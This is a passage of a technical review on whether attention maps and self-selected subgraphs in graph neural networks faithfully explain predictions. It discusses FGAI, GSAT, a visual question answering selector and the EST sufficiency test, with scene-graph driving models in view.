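El and colleagues justify averaging the heads by showing that the weights of different heads were positively correlated. The correlation was weak in the free model, though, and none of their models had more than two heads. *DARTS-GT* (Chakraborty and Minary, 2025) measured the effect of individual heads by switching them off one at a time. It then took the five heads that mattered most for each prediction and compared the 10 per cent of nodes that each attended to most.

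On graphs of peptides (short chains of amino acids), the average overlap between two heads was between 0.067 and 0.129 for the three models. Two random selections of 10 per cent of the nodes would share 1 per cent of all nodes and together cover 19 per cent, an overlap of 0.053. The most important heads therefore attended to the same nodes little more than chance would produce, and an average of their maps would describe none of them well.

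Chakraborty and Minary also found that a head's appearance was a poor guide to its effect. In one peptide graph, the most important head of a GraphGPS model had a mostly dark map, while a more colourful head had about a third as much effect. In a plain graph transformer, an evenly coloured head mattered more than one that concentrated on a single node. These examples don't establish how often appearance misleads.

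The closest comparison of retrained models on driving scenes uses attribution methods instead of attention. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 116 graph networks on scene graphs to predict what the car carrying the camera does, such as steering left slowly. The data and design were the same, and only the randomness in training varied. The 32 best networks performed within 5 per cent of the top one, but their explanations differed significantly. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem. Their result doesn't show whether the networks relied on different evidence or the explanations were unreliable.

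Similar disagreements occur between networks that produce their own explanations. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to redundancy, which arises when training does too little to keep the explanations concise.

### Training attention to stay the same

A map can also change within one model when the input changes slightly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, propose a modified form of attention called FGAI that should prevent this. Let $w$ be the original attention weights of a node over its neighbours and $\tilde w$ the modified ones. $V_k$ is the share of the $k$ highest weights that two sets have in common, $y$ is the output, and $D$ is a distance between outputs. The definition has four conditions:

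$$V_{k_1}(\tilde w, w) \ge \beta_1, \qquad V_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho) \ge \beta_2$$

$$D\big(y(\tilde w), y(w)\big) \le \alpha_1, \qquad D\big(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)\big) \le \alpha_2$$

The conditions on the left keep the top neighbours and the output close to those of the original model. The conditions on the right keep both stable under all noise $\rho$ and $\delta$ up to size $R$. The output needs its own conditions because weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 rank three neighbours in the same order as weights of 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049, but can give a very different output.

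The definition adds noise to the attention weights rather than the graph, because Hu and colleagues reason that any disturbance of the graph will eventually show up in the attention. But the condition on the top neighbours then depends only on the gaps between the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, noise can make the first two equal by moving each by 0.1. With weights of 0.9, 0.051 and 0.049, it would have to move each of the first two by more than 0.4. A concentrated map therefore meets the condition more easily, even if adding one edge to the graph would produce a completely different map.

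To find suitable weights, Hu and colleagues minimise

$$D\big(y(\tilde w), y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 L_{k_1}(w, \tilde w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\delta} D\big(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\rho} L_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho)$$

In each training step, the algorithm searches for the most damaging noise and then adjusts the attention to withstand it. Gradient methods can't handle the overlap $V_k$, so $L_k$ replaces it with the distance between two maps on their top $k$ entries, divided by $k$.

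This replacement seems to disable the last term. The two maps in that term differ only by the noise $\rho$, so their distance is the size of the noise on the top entries. The largest possible distance is $R/k$ for every map, so the term does not push training toward any particular map.

Hu and colleagues also tested versions of the objective with parts left out, and the results are consistent with this. For a graph attention network on one dataset, the map changed by almost the same amount under attack in every version. Leaving out either of the terms with $L_k$ had little effect on how stable the output was, but leaving out the $\lambda_2$ term increased the change in the output from 0.46 to 0.79.

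### Results under attack

Hu and colleagues tested FGAI on two networks of Amazon products, two networks of co-authors and a citation network. They attacked each graph by adding 20 nodes whose features they optimised to do as much damage as possible. The table shows F1 scores for the standard graph attention network (GAT) and for the same network with FGAI. The last two columns give the change in attention weights, as a Jensen–Shannon divergence per edge in units of 10⁻⁷.

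| Dataset | GAT, before → after | FGAI, before → after | Map change, GAT | Map change, FGAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Photo | 0.82 → 0.24 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 6.67 | 1.38 |
| Amazon CS | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 3.03 | 0.73 |
| Coauthor CS | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 22.9 | 5.17 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 5.31 | 1.10 |
| Citations | 0.68 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

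FGAI protects the predictions very well, and on four of the five datasets it reduces the change in the attention map by a factor of four or five. The attack is a severe test, but it differs from the errors we expect in a scene graph, such as a detector missing a parked car for one frame.

Hu and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which they removed up to half of the edges, starting with either the highest or the lowest attention, and measured how quickly the network lost its correct predictions. On the ordinary Amazon Photo graph, when they removed the most attended edges, the share of correct predictions fell by 1.28 percentage points for GAT and 1.21 for FGAI for each per cent of edges removed. When they removed the least attended edges, it fell by 0.38 and 0.26 points. Both maps therefore identified edges that mattered, and FGAI's stable map was not clearly better. Hu and colleagues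 also describe the methods as performing similarly on ordinary graphs.

After the attack, FGAI's results stayed about the same, but GAT's predictions improved as the least attended edges were removed. Hu and colleagues call this a complete loss of interpretability. The added nodes may instead have had low attention weights but very influential vectors, so that removing the least attended edges also removed the attack.

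### Is a stable map faithful?

A map that always highlights the own car would be perfectly stable, regardless of what information the model used. A poor model can also easily have a stable map. When GAT was combined with layer normalisation, a standard method that rescales the node vectors, its map on Amazon Photo changed almost as little as FGAI's, but the combined model's F1 score was only 0.44 even before the attack.

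On the citation network, GAT's attention map stayed nearly the same under attack, but its predictions collapsed, with its F1 score falling from 0.68 to 0.07. The attack changed FGAI's attention only about 10 per cent less than GAT's, and FGAI's F1 score did not change. Someone who judged the two models by the stability of their maps would have noticed little difference.

FGAI's definition doesn't require faithfulness either. The first condition keeps the top neighbours close to those of the original attention, so if the original map highlighted the wrong nodes, the stable one probably does too. The fourth condition requires the output to change little when the attention changes. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as no change under noise of any size, but then the output would not depend on the attention at all. Jain and Wallace treated such insensitivity in text classifiers as evidence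 against using attention as an explanation.

An unstable map can still be faithful. If a small change in the scene makes the model rely on a different car, a faithful map should change too. Instability may also do little harm when the map changes only among unimportant nodes. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports that the explanations of self-interpretable graph neural networks are inconsistent mostly on unimportant features.

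For scene graphs, sorting small input changes by their effect on the output would be more informative. If removing a distant parked car doesn't change the risk score, the brightest nodes should usually stay the same. But if a small change turns "safe" into "risky", the map should help explain why, and a map trained to stay the same may be less likely to do so.

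## Models that answer from a selected part of the scene graph

Most of the networks described so far use the whole graph, so it is unclear which part of it mattered. Another design tries to solve this by splitting the network into a selector $e$, which picks some of the nodes or edges, and a classifier $g$, which makes the prediction from that selection alone. The output for a graph $G$ is therefore $g(e(G))$. The selection is the explanation, and nothing outside it should affect the prediction. SAGPool, in the lane-change system, also drops nodes, but Yu and colleagues presented its scores as the explanation, not the set of nodes it kept.

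Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, give a theoretical reason for the split. They prove that if an ordinary graph network never gives two different inputs the same vector, the only perfectly faithful explanation of a prediction about a graph is the entire graph. That explanation would be useless because it would be the same whatever the network had learned. In a split network, a small selection can in principle be perfectly faithful.

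To answer only from the selected part of the scene graph, a model needs a hard selection, meaning that each node is either in or out. Softmax gives every node a nonzero weight, so every node still contributes a little. A node with a weight of 0.1 passes on a tenth of its vector, and a later layer can restore the full vector by multiplying by ten, but it can't restore a vector that was multiplied by zero.

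Hard selection is more difficult to train. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the error changes when a score changes slightly. A small change in a node's score usually doesn't change which nodes are selected, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero.

### Selecting objects to answer a question

In *Intrinsic Subgraph Generation for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering*, Tilli and Vu (2024) built a network that answers questions about images, such as "Is the woman to the left or to the right of the phone?" It receives the question and a scene graph made by human annotators, but not the image. The questions come from GQA, a dataset with about 113,000 images.

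A Transformer turns the question into four vectors, one for each layer of a graph attention network. In the last layer, the network scores each object by the dot product of the object's vector and the question vector. It keeps a fixed share of the objects, such as the top 15 per cent, and sets the vectors of the others to zero. Soft attention then combines the remaining vectors into one, and the network uses this vector and the question to choose an answer.

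Tilli and Vu train the selection with a method called I-MLE. It compares the current selection with the one the network would make if its scores moved in the direction that reduces the error. With $\theta$ for the scores, $z$ for the selection (1 for a selected node, 0 for the rest) and $L$ for the error, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\text{top}_k(\theta + \epsilon) - \text{top}_k(\theta' + \epsilon)\right], \qquad \theta' = \theta - \lambda \nabla_z L$$

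where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\lambda$ sets how far the scores move. Suppose the network keeps two of three objects, and leave out the noise. With $\lambda = 1$:

| Object | Score $\theta$ | Selected | $\nabla_z L$ | Moved score $\theta'$ | Selected after the move | Gradient for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2.0 | 1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1 |
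| Phone | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | −1 |

Training moves each score against its gradient, so the phone's score rises and the table's falls. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new scores would be 2.01, 1.78 and 1.55. The selection would stay the same, and the network would learn nothing from this example.

The selection barely reduced accuracy. For questions whose answer is an object, the table also shows how often the selection included the correct answer. Of the words in the question that could match an object, it shows what share the selection included.

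| Share of objects kept | Accuracy | Answer object selected | Question words selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.20% | 74.8% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 94.21% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| 25% | 94.72% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| 20% | 94.15% | 33.5% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 94.79% | 75.2% | 78.4% |
| 10% | 77.88% | – | – |

An earlier graph attention network without selection had reached 94.78 per cent. Tilli and Vu's network scored only 0.01 points higher, a difference of about 13 questions out of 132,062, and they chose the best of their six settings on the same questions, so the two networks are effectively equal.

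The drop at 10 per cent may be due to a training problem rather than too little evidence. *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) compared four ways of training the selection. AIMLE, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training, reached 94.26 per cent accuracy with only two objects, against 94.57 per cent for the same design without selection. I-MLE's accuracy ranged from 68 to 92 per cent depending on the settings. A method based on a soft approximation of the choice averaged only 31 per cent.

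### How people rated the selections

In the first study, 16 people made a total of 288 comparisons, each between two explanations for the same question. Each pair came from two of four sources: the network's own selection, a random selection, and two post-hoc methods, which explain a network after training. Tilli and Vu converted the choices into preference scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. They also computed three automatic measures. For the third, they replaced the vectors of the highlighted objects with random numbers and measured accuracy again, so a lower accuracy means that the objects mattered more.

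| Explanation | Preference score | Answer object included | Question words included | Accuracy after randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own selection | 0.52 | 75.2% | 78.4% | 37.1% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.35 | 89.1% | 59.7% | 33.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.09 | 8.1% | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Random | 0.04 | 30.6% | 29.8% | 52.1% |

Based on the scores, the network's own selection has a 60 per cent chance of being preferred to GNNExplainer's explanation. This lead could easily be due to chance, because the two were compared directly only about 48 times. People preferred GNNExplainer for several types of question, including those about attributes and relations.

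Tilli and Vu found that preference scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of question words, 0.84 with the answer object and −0.48 with accuracy after randomising. They compared only four explanation methods, so even a perfect match in rank order would occur by chance once in 24 times. In the follow-up, 60 raters made 1,080 comparisons between selections of equal size. Both word measures ranked the follow-up's three methods exactly as the raters did, but each had a one in six chance of doing so at random. The raters had no preference in 44 per cent of the comparisons.

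Even a reliable correlation would only be evidence about plausibility, because the raters judged whether the highlighted objects supported the answer and could not know which objects the network had used. Of the automatic measures, only the randomising test measures the network's behaviour, and it agreed least with the ratings. The network also has an advantage on question words because it selects objects by comparing them with the question.

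The randomising results also have problems. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients have identical figures in all five settings that Tilli and Vu tested, so the test may have randomised the same objects for both, perhaps the entire graph. Randomising a random selection of objects also lowered accuracy by 43 points, which suggests that the unfamiliar vectors caused much of the loss.

### Limiting information instead of size

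A fixed share of nodes is a poor limit because one question may depend on two objects and another on ten. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) proposes limiting the amount of information instead. Its method, GSAT, looks for a selection that contains as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the graph.

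GSAT computes a probability $p$ for every edge from the vectors of its two nodes. In each training step it keeps the edge with that probability, and the network predicts the label from the resulting graph. Training minimises the prediction error $L$ plus a penalty:

$$L + \beta \sum_{\text{edges}} \left[p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1 - p) \ln\frac{1 - p}{1 - r}\right]$$

Miao and colleagues usually set $r$ to 0.7. The penalty is then zero for an edge with a probability of 0.7 and 0.36 for one that is always present. The network can't rely on an edge that is missing 30 per cent of the time, so training raises the probabilities of the edges it needs, despite the penalty, and leaves the others near 0.7. The edges with probabilities close to 1 are the explanation.

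This worked well on tasks where the correct edges are known. GSAT's AUC for finding them was 99.6 on MUTAG and 83.4 on graphs of handwritten digits, while the best post-hoc methods reached 62.2 and 73.1. The digit network's accuracy also rose from 95.7 to 96.2 per cent. The method needs randomness, because results became much worse when Miao and colleagues used the probabilities as fixed weights instead of drawing edges at random.

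However, GSAT only partly excludes the unselected parts of the scene graph. The penalty for always removing an edge is 1.20, more than three times the penalty for always keeping it, so edges outside the explanation still appear in most training steps. GSAT also removes only edges, so an object that loses all its edges still contributes its own vector to the readout.

Miao and colleagues prove that the correct subgraph is an optimal solution to their general objective, but they assume that each label corresponds to exactly one subgraph, apart from random noise. The assumption fits a task in which one class contains a house pattern and the other a ring, but not driving, where many different arrangements of cars are risky.

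### Testing the selections against random ones

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested networks that produce their own explanations. One, GISST, learns importance scores for edges and features, with a penalty that keeps the explanation small. The others, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare parts of the graph with typical examples learned in training. Christiansen and colleagues ran them on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs, and compared each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size.

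Excluding two cases in which ProtGNN had not learned the task, the researchers tested 14 combinations of network and dataset. Keeping only the explanation preserved the result better than keeping only a random subgraph in 11 of them. Removing the explanation had a larger effect than removing a random subgraph in only seven. The explanations were therefore often sufficient, but in half the cases they were no more necessary than random parts of the graph.

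The worst result came from a version of PIGNN that classified every graph correctly on a task with two planted patterns. Removing its explanation changed whether the answer was correct in 1 per cent of graphs, while removing a random subgraph did so in 50 per cent. GISST did worse than random on every measure on one of the molecule datasets. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that explanations from the networks that use typical examples may be faithful to those examples but lose accuracy when translated back to nodes and edges.

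### Information that arrives before the selection

A selection can fail because the selected nodes already contain information about the others. Tilli and Vu want the answer to depend only on the selected objects, but their network selects them in the last of four layers, after three rounds of message passing. If the question is what the woman is holding, her vector may already contain information about the phone. The network can then select the woman, discard the phone and still answer "phone".

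The version that kept 20 per cent of the objects may have worked this way. For questions whose answer is an object, its selection included that object only a third of the time, yet its overall accuracy was 94.15 per cent. Unless its accuracy on these questions was very low, it must often have answered with an object it had not selected. Some answers may also have been predictable from the question alone. Tilli and Vu randomised only the selected objects. Randomising the unselected ones at the input, before any message passing, would show how much the network depends on them.

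Azzolin and colleagues list four design rules that should prevent such leaks:

- The classifier should start from the original features of the selected nodes, not from vectors the selector has already mixed.
- Unselected parts should get a weight of exactly zero.
- The readout should cover only the selection.
- Messages should travel only between neighbours, with no shortcuts across the graph.

Tilli and Vu's network follows the second and third rules but breaks the first. GSAT follows the first but breaks the second and third.

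Azzolin and colleagues added the missing rules to six existing designs and retrained them. Their faithfulness score combines sufficiency and necessity on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in per cent.

| Network and data | Rule added | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGE, molecules | Exact zeros | 33 → 46 | 82 → 84 |
| GSAT, planted patterns | Exact zeros | 61 → 24 | 92 → 53 |
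| GSAT, planted patterns of varying size | Readout over selection | 60 → 65 | 90 → 90 |
| CIGA, planted patterns | Original features | 38 → 49 | 46 → 53 |
| LECI, coloured digits | All three it lacked | 48 → 61 | 26 → 75 |
| LECI, sentences | All three it lacked | 26 → 16 | 83 → 81 |

Restricting the readout was the most dependable change, improving faithfulness in 10 of the 15 cases where the researchers expected a small part of the graph to be enough. Exact zeros helped RAGE but ruined GSAT on the planted patterns. Azzolin and colleagues attribute GSAT's failure to the difficulty of training with exact zeros. They suggest more advanced training techniques, and I-MLE was designed for this problem. On the sentences, explanation scores tended to be similar across the whole graph, so there may have been no small part worth selecting.

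Following all four rules does not guarantee a faithful selection. Even if the classifier receives only the selected nodes, the selector has processed the entire graph, so a change outside those nodes can alter the selection and, with it, the answer.

### A selection that encodes the answer

In an extreme case, the selector works out the answer itself and passes it to the classifier through its choice of nodes. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then picks the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green one otherwise. The classifier answers "yes" for violet and "no" for green.

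This network is always right, and its classifier answers from the selection alone. But the explanation shows a green or violet node, never the red and blue nodes that determined the answer. Swapping the roles of green and violet would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT and four other designs can reach the best possible accuracy in this way if every graph contains a suitable node for each class. Driving scenes could easily meet this condition. If every graph has nodes for the left and right lanes, a selector could pick the left lane for "safe" and the right lane for "risky". Without such nodes, the selector can encode the class in its choice of a larger subgraph. There are 1,140 ways to choose three objects out of 20, and a yes-or-no answer requires only two distinct choices.

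An information limit doesn't prevent a selection that only encodes the label, and may even encourage it. With two equally common labels, such a selection carries one bit of information about the graph, the minimum for a perfect prediction. A selection of the cars that made each clip risky would vary from clip to clip. It would carry more information, so GSAT's general objective would penalise it more.

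To test whether networks can learn such codes, Azzolin and colleagues trained them to highlight irrelevant nodes that the researchers had chosen, much as Pruthi and colleagues had trained text models to hide words. On the handwritten digits, GSAT learned to highlight background pixels and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy. The accuracy of another design, DIR, rose from 42 to 95 per cent, which suggests that a code can be easier to learn than a useful selection.

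Codes also appeared without this kind of training, though the researchers had adjusted the settings to favour small explanations. Each figure in the table is the share of explanations that a test rejected. The tests include two of sufficiency, fidelity− and a new one called EST, described below.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by fidelity− | Typical selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
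| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9% | 86.8% | 54.1% | Green and violet nodes |
| DIR, coloured nodes | 98.0% | 70.2% | 27.7% | Green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | 99.5% | 68.9% | Background pixels |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | 2.4% | 1.3% | The digit |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83.0% | 4.3% | 1.7% | Emotional words |
| GSAT, sentences | 84.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

The same design can therefore produce a sensible selection on one dataset and a code on another, and accuracy doesn't reveal which has happened.

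### A stricter test of sufficiency

Fidelity− can miss a code because it tries only one change. For example, suppose the selector picks the green node in a graph that also has six red and four blue nodes. If we keep only the green node, the selector counts a tie between red and blue and picks green again, so the explanation passes. A test that deletes random edges also misses the code, because the task depends only on the number of nodes.

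EST, the extension sufficiency test, tries many graphs that contain the selection and any part of the rest, and records the largest change in the output:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big)$$

$R$ is the selection and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In the example, one such graph lacks four of the red nodes. This puts blue ahead, so the selector switches to violet and the answer changes, even though the green node is still there. The explanation is therefore not sufficient.

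With 50 altered graphs per explanation, EST rejected at least about half of the planted codes in cases where an older test had rejected almost none. Its rejection rate rose to about 65 per cent with more attempts, while other tests levelled off at around 17 per cent or didn't improve. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that EST may also reject a faithful explanation if an altered graph is too unlike the training data. They accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

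EST can't detect irrelevant edges in an explanation, which is why GSAT passed by selecting whole sentences. A necessity test can help if it deletes the same number of edges however large the explanation is, because adding irrelevant edges makes it less likely to delete an important one. In the 2025 study by Azzolin and colleagues, GSAT's score on such a test fell from 54 to 34 when the explanation grew from the top 30 per cent of edges to the top 90 per cent. On the usual version, which deletes each edge with a fixed probability, the score rose from 18 to 21.

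Questions about missing objects are another problem for scene graphs. Tilli and Vu give the example "Are there either pizza trays or hand soaps in the image?", to which the correct answer is "no". EST only removes objects, so a network that checks for these objects correctly would still answer "no" after every removal, and any selection would pass. Testing such an explanation would require adding a pizza tray to the graph and checking whether the network selects it and changes its answer.
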